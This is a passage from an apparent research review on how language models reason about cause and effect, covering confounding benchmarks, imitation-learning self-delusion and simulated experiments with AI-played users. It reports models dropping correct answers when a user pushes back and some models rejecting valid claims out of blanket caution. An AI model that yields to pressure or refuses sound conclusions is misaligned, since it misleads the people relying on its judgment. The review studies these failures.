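Okumura takes the recovery in the second experiment as further evidence that the models had the ability all along. The recovery does show that they can give reasons for doubt once someone raises the subject. However, the extra sentence names the topic on which the judge scores the reply, and a request to reconsider suggests that something was wrong. The scoring guide gives a 2 for "There may be confounders." In five of the six scenarios the model still had no data to examine, so it could pass with a general remark. Okumura did not try a neutral request, such as asking the model to think again, which would have shown how much the hint contributed.

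Models sometimes change a correct answer just because a user challenges it. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether the causal reasoning in 304 short cases was valid or flawed. The next message always suggested that the model's answer might be wrong and asked it to rethink. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 61.5%, and that of a Claude Sonnet model from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 61.8% to 87.2%. Many of the abandoned answers had correctly called the reasoning flawed, so the request to reconsider removed correct warnings. Chang's challenge was blunter than Okumura's and the models were older, but the result shows that a model can change its answer without having assessed the evidence any better.

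Another way to test for a hidden ability is to examine a model's internal activations. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, gave 22 open-weight models medical claims with known grades of evidence. A simple classifier trained on the activations could partly distinguish strong support from weak, with a median score of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grades that the models stated were no better than chance. However, the classifier relied largely on the wording of the claims and failed to carry over to new medical topics or grading systems, so this gap may not reflect knowledge that the models have but do not express. Even when a classifier can extract information from a model, the model may not be able to use it in an answer.

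### Caution without discrimination

In every one of Okumura's scenarios, the right answer was to withhold a causal conclusion, so a model that mentioned confounders in every reply would score 100%. Such a score could reflect general caution, a tendency to warn whatever the evidence, rather than discrimination, which means warning more often when the evidence is weak than when it is sound. Measuring discrimination requires some sound cases, such as a firm that chose by lottery which consultants got AI. If a model warned about confounding in 98% of both the flawed cases and the lottery cases, its warnings would not help a reader tell the two apart. CausalDS avoids this problem by counting false abstentions as well as missed ones.

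Chang's test and the larger benchmark it belongs to, described in *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), include valid claims, some based on randomized trials, lotteries or natural experiments. Both papers report the following results for 50 valid and 50 flawed claims.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Flawed claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
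| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 or 4.5; the papers differ) | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

Haiku rejected most of the valid claims as well as nearly all the flawed ones. A test with only flawed claims would have missed this, because all five models did about equally well on those. Haiku still distinguished between the two kinds to some extent, accepting 40% of the valid claims and 4% of the flawed ones. Because there were only 50 valid claims, its true acceptance rate for them could be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

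Some of these errors have little to do with evidence. Haiku rejected the valid claim that striking a match caused it to light, on the grounds that a match also needs oxygen. The answer key can also be too strict. It marks as flawed the claim that printing money to cover deficits caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, on the grounds that the story doesn't compare this policy with others. All six models that Geng and colleagues tested on this case accepted the claim, as many economists would.

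Newer models can also be too cautious even when they can often tell which hypotheses have support. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the results of related experiments and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was to be true. Half the hypotheses had experimental support. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, the models would assign the supported one a higher probability about three times in four. But their probabilities were generally too low, and by average squared error they were no more accurate than always answering 50%.

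Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on such questions, and it became better at both judging how confident to be and ranking hypotheses. When they left one of the three fields of biology out of the training, the improvement in confidence carried over to that field, but the improvement in ranking did not. It may be easier to teach a model a suitable level of caution than to teach it when caution is warranted.

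### Effects where there are none

Models can also be too quick to infer a causal effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adapted a task that psychologists use to study illusions of causality in people. Its 1,000 lists each described 20 to 100 invented patients, stating whether each took a treatment and whether each recovered. In every list, the recovery rate was the same with and without the treatment.

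The models had to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, with no explanation. GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33. The researchers considered 0 the correct answer. Gemini gave it in 20.5% of cases, Claude in 4.6% and GPT-4o mini never. Invented treatments did not get lower ratings than real ones.

These models are old, and the instruction to answer with only a number prevented them from writing out the comparison. Zero was also not always the only reasonable answer, because some lists were about well-established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, and a few dozen patients without a visible benefit are weak evidence against a drug known to work. The experiment has the same gap as Okumura's, since a model that always answered 0 would get a perfect score. Carro and colleagues included no lists in which the treatment helped, so the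 results do not show whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher.

### When the request comes with data

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave models practical requests with data in which past decisions had affected the outcomes. In one setting, child-welfare workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody investigates. But the records include children whose families were investigated and perhaps helped, which may have lowered their risk.

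Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers investigated 60% of the children with a certain set of recorded characteristics. Another report followed for 10% of the investigated children and 30% of the others. A model trained on all the records would predict a risk of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% for children with these characteristics. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the risk without an investigation is 30%. One solution is to train only on the records of children whom nobody investigated.

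The basic request describes the setting and the columns, shows ten rows and asks for code, without hinting at the problem. Zhang and Coston tested six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, and five newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The table shows how often the replies mentioned the problem and how often the code dealt with it.

| Setting | Older models: mentioned | Older models: solved in code | Newer models: mentioned | Newer models: solved in code |
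|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 17% | 0% | 80% | 23% |
| Job training | 16% | 20% | 81% | 78% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

The older models rarely flagged the problem even when given the data, which fits Okumura's general picture. The newer ones often did, so a practical request does not by itself stop them from flagging it. They did best in code on the job-training data, which Zhang and Coston suspect they had encountered in textbooks and papers on causal inference. In the healthcare data, fewer than 1% of patients had received the extra care in question, so the policy could have distorted the predictions for most patients only slightly. Some of the failures to flag the problem there may have been reasonable.

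In 57% of the child-welfare replies, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that ignored it. Most of these replies warned that the predictions did not show what the risk would be without an investigation. The warning is useful to someone who reads the explanation, but not to someone who only runs the code.

Geng and colleagues found a similar gap in older models, which named the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 cases but failed to act on it in about half of the 1,000. GPT-4o, for instance, said national wealth could explain why countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, but still concluded that the evidence weakly supported a link. The size of the gap depends heavily on the cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to act on a flaw it had named in 55% of the 1,000 cases, but accepted only 1.5% of the flawed claims in another set of 1,360. Okumura's scoring cannot detect the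 gap, because a reply that names a confounder and then recommends the policy anyway can count as a warning.

Zhang and Coston also added a plain description of how the decisions affect outcomes and how the agency would use the predictions. The newer models' code then solved the problem in 448 of 450 replies, and the older models' code in a little over half. This is better evidence than Okumura's that models have an ability they often don't use, because the data stayed the same and the score depended on the code. But the description supplies much of the diagnosis, and every dataset had the problem. A model that had learned to discard all treated cases would do equally well on this test, but it would also discard good data where the treatment had made no difference.

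## Learning cause and effect from records of other people's choices

A language model's training text is largely a record of people acting on knowledge that the text does not show. A trader writes "buy" without mentioning the tip behind it, and a doctor records the prescription but not how ill the patient looked. A model trained to predict such text learns what well-informed people do next, which can mislead it when it has to act without their information.

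### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) reduces the problem to a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many games, which show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

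The model predicts these records as well as anyone could. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once it sees the choice, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

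because the expert would never have opened box 1 if the prize were in box 2. The predicted chance of winning is then

P(win | opened 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The model would have predicted a win with equal certainty if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The choice then says nothing about where the prize is, and the chance that it is in box 1 stays at one half:

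P(win | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is the adjustment formula from the hospital example, with the prize's location in place of asthma. The expert's perfect record is a correlation produced by the expert's policy, and it disappears when someone picks at random.

The calculation depends on the prize's location being set before the player chooses a box. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the model's certainty would be justified.

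### Losing and growing more confident

Over many rounds, a self-delusion can prevent a model from learning from its mistakes. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model of this expert then plays without knowing which machine is best.

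Suppose the model picks a machine and wins nothing. If it treats the pick as the expert's, the probability that this machine is the best one becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

This is up from 1/5, even though the machine just lost. If the model treats the pick as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13.

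Further losses on the same machine don't correct the error. Each loss is three-to-one evidence against the machine, but the model treats its own choice as six-to-one evidence in favor. So the odds it gives this machine over any other double with every loss.

The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its picks as the expert's, it got stuck on a bad machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played the same machine 19 times and won 5 rounds. When it treated its picks as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each run.

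### How this differs from ordinary confounding

Ortega and colleagues state in a footnote that self-delusions are unrelated to "observational confounding". Ordinary confounding leads to mistakes about what a record shows, such as underestimating the benefit of intensive care. A self-delusion can occur even when a model has the whole causal structure right, including how the prize's location determines the expert's choice. The model goes wrong only when it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it.

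The two problems are related, though. The same paper calls the prize's location a confounder, and an analyst who estimated the value of opening a box at random from the records alone would also get 100%. The problems still need different remedies. Adding the prize's location to the records would help the analyst, but the model would still have to keep track of which choices were its own.

Records of behavior often leave out the reasons for it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from drone footage. Human drivers slow down when they see the tail lights of the car in front, but the footage doesn't show the lights. The book's general point is that copying an expert does not guarantee the expert's results when something unrecorded affects both the action and the outcome.

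### Guesses that turn into facts

In a conversation, the user's words are observations, which give a language model evidence of things it cannot see, such as what the user knows or intends. The model's own words are actions and don't provide such evidence. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't distinguish between the two will draw false conclusions from its own words.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author, because people who named an author in the training data usually knew who it was. Ortega and colleagues add that if people put such text into a later training set, the next model will learn such guesses as fact. They expect the problem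 to be small when the conversation reveals most of the information hidden from the model.

There is little direct evidence of this in language models. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a similar game with ten actions. They showed the models histories in which one action occurred up to 100 times. The smallest model (2 billion parameters) chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. The researchers suggest that this tendency comes from training on text.

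The small model's behavior looks like the slot-machine delusion, but it may only have been repeating a pattern in its prompt. The larger model mostly avoided this behavior, so passive training doesn't make it inevitable. The larger model's main fault was settling too early on the best option it had found so far, and it tried only about 65% of the ten options over 50 rounds.

Douglas and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model wrongly predicts its own future behavior. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Suppose the training records come from players who choose at random. Of every 16 games, 8 start with a heart and 4 of these win, while 8 start with a diamond and 2 of these win. Two thirds of the winning games start with a heart,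 so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart, although it would win every time if it started with a diamond and kept imitating winners. Diamond starts win less often in the records because most of those players choose a heart later, a mistake the model would not make.

### Asking the expert what to do next

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, a training method in which the model predicts what the expert would do, then makes its own choice, and the game continues from that choice. The expert reveals what the right action would have been. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the expert's action, but the model's memory contains the action it actually took. In the prize game, the model would open boxes at random and find a frog half the time, so it would learn to predict a 50% chance of winning after its own choices.

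This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, which a fixed set of records can't provide. If the expert opened box 1 and the model picks box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened. Switching to a game where the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because that game had the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues called learning from records alone an open problem.

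Language adds a complication because any word may come from either the user or the model. The model would have to learn separately what each word implies when a person wrote it and when the model did. If each word has two possible values, there are 8 possible three-word sequences, but 64 once each word is also labeled with who wrote it.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can correct its delusions without an expert by training on the results of its own actions. They trained a small model to open a padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches was always the same, but the other five changed from game to game. The model learned from experts who knew the full code, so it came to predict that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, even though it was guessing. After the model trained on its own games, with failures marked as failures, the error in its predictions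 fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its predictions now reflected that it was guessing, but its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no information about the correct setting of the five changing switches.

A similar difficulty arises in post-training, when a model learns to imitate a teacher that has extra information, such as the solution to a problem. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that this information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use, but harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorize it. In one experiment the review describes, the extra information reduced the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17%, although it helped models trained simply to follow instructions.

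### Why more records may not help

Ortega and colleagues argue that more training data would not solve the problem in the prize game, because the records would still be misleading even if they contained every possible sequence of events. Douglas and colleagues add that a larger model would not help either, since the original model already predicts its data correctly.

The same argument applies to causal confusion, in which a model is wrong about what causes what. Suppose councils grit their roads when they expect ice, and their records include gritting and accidents but not the temperature or the region. In this invented example, accidents occur on 20% of gritted days that turn out icy and 4% of those that stay mild. In a cold region, where 90% of gritted days are icy, the accident rate on gritted days is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4% = 18.4%. In a warmer region, where 30% are icy, it is 8.8%.

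A model trained on equal numbers of gritted days from both regions predicts a rate of 13.6%, which is wrong for both. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same 13.6%. Adding records from the warmer region would lower the figure, but it would be correct for that region only if the whole training set had the same share of icy days as that region.

Gritting also appears to cause accidents in the records, because most ungritted days are warm. If a council stopped gritting for this reason, it would have many icy, ungritted days, which are very rare in the records.

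*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports this kind of failure in simulated control tasks. When the researchers changed how often the hidden conditions occurred, the success of every ordinary imitation method fell to nearly zero. Versions that adjusted for the causal structure kept much more of their performance, although one failed completely on the hardest tasks.

### Compression and explanation

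We have good reason to expect large language models to do better than this argument implies. A model that predicts well has to compress its data, and the true causal structure is often the most compact description. A rule linking gritting to accidents needs a different number for every climate, while a rule about ice covers all of them. As models get better at compression, they might replace rules like the one about gritting with rules like the one about ice.

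Some evidence from imitation learning supports this. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that an imitator can do worse when it has more information. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving system that learns from recordings that include the car's own brake light. The light comes on only when the driver brakes, so it predicts braking almost perfectly. A system that relies on it will brake only if the light is already on.

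In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) built a toy version of this problem and found that deeper networks learned faster to respond to the obstacle instead of the light. They then trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters on more than 8,300 hours of people playing video games. Increasing model size and training more both reduced the models' dependence on misleading cues.

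In the toy problem, however, the obstacle was visible. A hidden cause is harder to learn, though not always impossible. A network might infer cold weather from its many effects, such as gritting, heavy coats and heating bills. Gregor Mendel similarly inferred hereditary factors that he could not see, but he did so by crossing pea plants, which is an intervention. In the prize game, "the opened box contains the prize" is a compact description of the expert's records, and they contain no exceptions that would require a better theory. That rule is still a bad guide for someone who has to guess which box to open.

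Language models also have an advantage over an imitator of drivers, because text often states causes outright. People learn most of their science from books, without running the experiments, and a model could do the same. Skeptics reply that a model might learn to reproduce discussions of causality without using them in its own decisions, an objection similar to one in the dispute over causal parrots. GPT-6 Astra's results on CausalDS are evidence against a strong version of this doubt. However, the gap between warnings and code in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare test is close to what skeptics would predict.

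### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

A record of choices is more useful if the choices were experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could "learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook" about earlier experiments.

The main test has five variables, A to E. In each episode, a program draws a new causal graph and new strengths for its arrows. The agent has enough turns to set each variable once, to 4 or −4, and see how the others respond. It must then make one particular variable as large as possible. The training records come from an expert that intervenes on every variable in turn, works out the structure and takes the best action. The agent learns only to predict the expert's actions and never acts during training.

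In the training graphs, D never affects E, directly or indirectly, though the two may correlate because of a common cause. In the test graphs, D lies on the main causal path to E. The trained agent still earned close to the highest possible reward, and its actions matched the best strategy more often than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations alone. An agent that had learned fixed facts about the variables would not use D to raise E, so the trained agent had learned a method for finding causes that it could apply to a link absent from its training.

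Agents that could only watch the new system did much worse than those that could intervene in it. Performance also fell when training was less varied. The main experiment allowed 1,277 different graph structures. With 428, the agent did less well on the new links, and with 195 it did poorly.

The agents could also learn which experiments to run. In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. The agents learned to do the same for combinations of variables they had never seen together.

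These results are compatible with the prize-or-frog problem because this expert's actions don't depend on information missing from the record. While experimenting, it goes through the variables in order, whatever the graph looks like, so its choices contain no information about the structure. Its final action depends on the results of the experiments, which are in the record. The equivalent in the prize game would be an expert who looks into both boxes before choosing, and a model could safely copy that behavior.

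### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues also tested records in which the expert's choices could not reveal the right rule. In each training scene, the rewarded object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so the reward could have depended on any of the three. The agents also learned to predict a short explanation, which always mentioned shape for one group and texture for another. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. The first group chose the object with the unique shape, and the second chose the one with the unique texture.

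The explanations thus gave the agents information they could not get from the choices alone. But the agents presumably would have followed a false explanation just as readily, since nothing in the training data could have contradicted it.

The researchers then tried a text version of a related task on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, without finetuning it. The model could change one feature of an object, see whether choosing that object earned a reward, and use the results to make a final choice. The prompt contained four complete games in which the reward depended on one of two features, such as color or shape, while in the test game it depended on the third feature. Chinchilla could solve the test game only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

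The model needed good examples. The researchers sampled ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on practice games. The expert's choice of experiments also mattered. In the main test, the expert always tried color, then shape, then texture. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the answer, the model did far worse on games about texture, because none of its examples showed anyone testing texture.

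Instructions can also make up for an unclear record, as in the video-game project. Players had to press three red buttons to open a door, but many pressed them while turning around, so the recordings didn't make it obvious that the buttons mattered. Yue and colleagues report that their model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without text instructions, and in about 80% when told to press them.

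### A transformer that reads about interventions

Pearl argued in 2018 that systems trained only to predict data cannot reason about interventions or counterfactuals. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested this claim in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025) on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The researchers used structural causal models with four variables. Each variable equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the earlier variables plus random noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible models. The researchers turned these models into text in a simple invented language. One kind of text names a causal model, lists the variables someone has set (none, one or two) and gives the resulting values. The other kind contains a counterfactual question and its exact answer.

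For example, suppose V2 equals V1 plus noise. In one case V1 was 1.1 and V2 was 1.4, so the noise was 0.3. If someone had set V1 to −2 in that same case, V2 would have been −2 + 0.3 = −1.7.

For 1,000 of the causal models, the transformer saw only the data and never a counterfactual question. It still answered counterfactual questions about them almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.2 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. It did equally well on the causal models whose counterfactuals it had seen. It could not have memorized the answers for the 1,000 models, so it must have worked out their structure from the data and applied a method it had learned from the others.

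Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal structure inside the network. A simple classifier could recover many of the causal model's weights from the network's activations better than chance, though some much more accurately than others. In one example, they altered the activations so that the classifier's output for one weight changed from 0 to 1. The transformer's answers changed to match the altered causal model, which suggests that it was using this internal representation.

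The experiment refutes the broad claim that a network trained to predict text can never get beyond correlations. It doesn't refute the causal hierarchy theorem, because the transformer had data from interventions, thousands of worked counterfactuals about similar systems, and a world where every equation had the same simple form. The text also labeled every intervention as an intervention, and the sources of noise were independent, so there were no hidden confounders. Ordinary text is less helpful because it often reports that a patient took a drug without saying whether a doctor chose it for that patient or a trial assigned it at random.

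### Two games with the same records

Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data need not be observational, as do Butkus and Kriegeskorte. The results of an experiment are still experimental when someone else reads about them. What a model can learn from a record therefore depends on how the people in it made their choices, and on whether the text explains those choices.

In a second version of the prize game, both boxes always contain a prize and the expert opens one at random. The records would look the same as in the first game, because the expert still opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. But in this version, a model that picks at random and is certain of winning is right. As with Brulé's two models of a drug, more records would not help a model tell the games apart, and neither would a larger network or better compression.

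One sentence saying that the expert knew where the prize was would be enough. A few random picks would also be enough, since the chance of making ten in the original game without finding a frog is 1 in 1,024. In principle, passive training can teach a model to understand that sentence and to carry out that test. If the records contain only the expert's choices and their results, the model still needs either that sentence or the random picks.

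## Simulated experiments on imaginary users

Not knowing how a choice came about also causes problems when researchers use a language model to imitate people. To compare two versions of a product, a company can ask a model to play a few hundred customers, show each one both versions and compare the answers. This costs much less than recruiting people, and it looks like a randomized experiment because the researcher decides who sees what. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats random assignment in the simulated sample as holding "by construction".

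In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University argue that the result is closer to an observational study. In the text that models learn from, people often chose their own treatments, so the treatment is a clue to who they are. A model may use the assigned treatment as the same kind of clue and simulate a different person in each condition, which the researchers call user drift.

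### Two health coaches

In their example, a researcher compares two AI health coaches, and the prompt describes the simulated user only as a 30-year-old man. The first coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the second in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model simulating the user may play a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second. If the simulated user prefers the second coach, the reason may be that the coach is more helpful or that the less active man is easier to please.

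Let A be the treatment, Y the outcome, L what the prompt specifies about the user, and X everything it leaves open. In a real experiment, the average outcome under treatment a is

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

The simulation instead produces

E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. The first averages over a fixed population, like the adjustment formula in the hospital example, and the second averages over a population that shifts with the treatment.

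Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all 30-year-old men are serious athletes. Outside the experiment, 75% of the athletes and 25% of the other men choose a technical coach, so 75% of the men with technical coaches are athletes. Whichever coach they have, 40% of the athletes are satisfied, compared with 80% of the other men, so the two coaches are equally good.

| | Satisfied with technical coach | Satisfied with general coach |
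|---|---|---|
| Real experiment | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60% |
| Simulation with drift | 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 80% = 50% | 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70% |

In the simulation, the general coach appears 20 points better only because the population shifted. Drift can also reverse a real effect. If the technical coach raised satisfaction by 10 points in both groups, it would still look 10 points worse.

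A comparison between conditions can work even when the simulated users are inaccurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an assumption under which a model's errors about a person cancel out. If the model overstates a man's satisfaction by 10 points in both conditions, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. Drift violates this assumption because it makes the error depend on the condition.

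Language models encode some information about who gets which treatment. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) removed the drug from descriptions of registered clinical trials, and a language model still identified the class of drug 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A model with that information could also infer from the drug what the patient is like.

### Traits that no treatment can change

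Nobody can directly observe which man the model has in mind. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the simulated user about negative control outcomes, which are traits that the treatment cannot affect, such as race. If the answers differ between conditions, the user has changed. The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

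Here Z is the trait. The distance is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

In the invented example, suppose that 80% of the athletes and 40% of the other men once played on a school team. Then 70% of the simulated users with the technical coach would say they had, and 50% of those with the general coach, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. This understates the drift, since the share of athletes differs by 0.5 between the two groups. If race were unrelated to being an athlete, a question about race would give a distance of 0 despite the drift.

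A poor control can also produce a false positive. In one experiment, simulated users read a statement about border security and then say how high a priority the government should give to terrorism. The statement might change a real person's answer too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their book experiment, where the model has a conversation about a book and then has to say whether it had heard of it.

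Self-descriptions may also fail to reveal some drift. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models told to be neutral on a trait correctly described themselves as neutral, but their choices on unrelated matters still shifted, which distorted the estimated treatment effects.

### Drift in six models

Lin and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-30B, along with GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. The initial prompt gave only age and sex, taken from real survey respondents. They ran most models on 100 such personas, with 30 trials per persona in each condition, but ran Gemini on only 10 personas, with five trials.

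In the survey experiment, one condition opened with an argument for making border security a top concern, and the other with an argument for putting reform ahead of enforcement. The model then rated reducing illegal immigration as a high or low priority. In the other two experiments, the simulated user asked an AI agent to recommend a book or a movie. The agent described the title favorably or unfavorably, and the user then said how likely they were to read or watch it.

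Before any adjustment, the researchers found substantial differences in the control traits across models and experiments. They chart the distances but give no summary figures. Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted by far the most in the survey, but it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted in the movie experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. The movie results fit this idea, but the survey results do not.

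The raw distances are hard to interpret because chance alone produces some difference. For an evenly split yes-or-no trait, the average distance without any drift would be about 0.10 with 30 trials per condition and about 0.25 with Gemini's five. Lin and colleagues mention this upward bias but don't subtract it.

They then tried to reduce the drift by adding details to each simulated user's description. After the treatment, they asked the user about a trait such as income, picked one of the user's answers at random, and added it to the description for both conditions. They repeated this in steps, first for region, income, education, marital status and religion, then for twenty questions about the topic of the experiment, such as whether the person worked in an industry that often employs immigrants.

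In the survey, general details at first increased drift for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. Specifying religion reduced it in many models, and the targeted questions reduced it further until it leveled off. The results for books and movies were mixed. Drift fell clearly for Gemma-4-31B in both experiments and for Qwen3 with movies, but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated treatment effects changed during the early steps and then settled.

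Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers should add details specific to the experiment. This is sensible, but the general details always came first, so the type of detail is confounded with the number of details already in the prompt. Part of the decline could also be an artifact, because if extra details make a simulated user's answer 95% predictable, the distance expected by chance alone falls from about 0.10 to 0.04. The experiments have no human comparison group, so a stable estimate could still be wrong.

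### The price of groceries

An earlier study, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023), did have human data. It asked both GPT-4o-mini and about 1,000 Americans whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. Demand among the human respondents fell as the price rose. Demand among the simulated customers rose at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

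To see why, they asked the model to fill in facts that the prompt had left out. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and a competing product, and a later expiration date. These are reasonable guesses about a real shop, where a high price may mean that everything is expensive, but in an experiment the researcher changes only the current price.

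Adding details helped only up to a point. In a later comparison with human choices, a description with 14 demographic facts gave an average error of 0.225 in the probability of buying. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097. The error then rose as the researchers added further traits, such as risk aversion and financial literacy, reaching 0.203 with 25 traits.

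Gui and Toubia think the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. For example, when they stated a competitor's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor's product. Real shoppers are rarely so attentive to price. A detailed persona can therefore reduce drift but make the simulated person less realistic, and Lin and colleagues' distance would not detect that loss of realism.

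### Telling the model that the price was random

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $5" could mean that a shop happens to charge $5 or that a researcher has set the price to $5. The correct answer depends on which is meant, so no model can answer correctly in both cases if the wording is the same. They propose telling the model about the experiment's design, although researchers usually hide this from human participants.

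In principle this should work. If the model accounts for the fact that the treatment was assigned at random, the treatment provides no information about the person, so P(X | A, L) becomes P(X | L) and the two formulas agree.

When the prompt stated that the price was "randomly and uniformly drawn" from a given range, errors fell by 1% to more than 60% across models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. The new prompt differed in two other ways. It told the model to act as an expert predicting a customer's behavior instead of as the customer, and its price range was centered on the product's regular price. A model could use that range to judge whether a price was high without understanding randomization.

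Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, kept the original customer prompt and added an introduction explaining that the study systematically varied the prices. All five models they tried, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reproduced the human pattern only with the introduction. Judging by its written reasoning, GPT-4o had declined to buy at a price of zero because it took the price for a mistake, but with the introduction it accepted that the product was free. This is some evidence that the model used the information about how the price was set. However, the introduction also gave the price range relative to the regular price, and the models only had to match the general pattern to succeed.

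Telling a model how an experiment was designed doesn't correct its other errors. In a crowdfunding game, Kong and colleagues told the simulated players that they had been "randomly assigned" to one of two conditions. GPT-4o still got the direction of the effect wrong because it misunderstood what a refund bonus revealed about a project. It got the direction right only when given instructions on how to reason, while GPT-5 needed only the description of the experiment.

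The explanation can matter during finetuning too. Gui and Toubia finetuned GPT-4o-mini on their survey data mixed with Amazon records that contained only purchases. The error on new product categories was 0.233 when neither the training nor the test prompts described the pricing experiment, and 0.120 when both did. Describing it only in the test prompts gave an error of 0.126, so most of the improvement did not require changing the training prompts.

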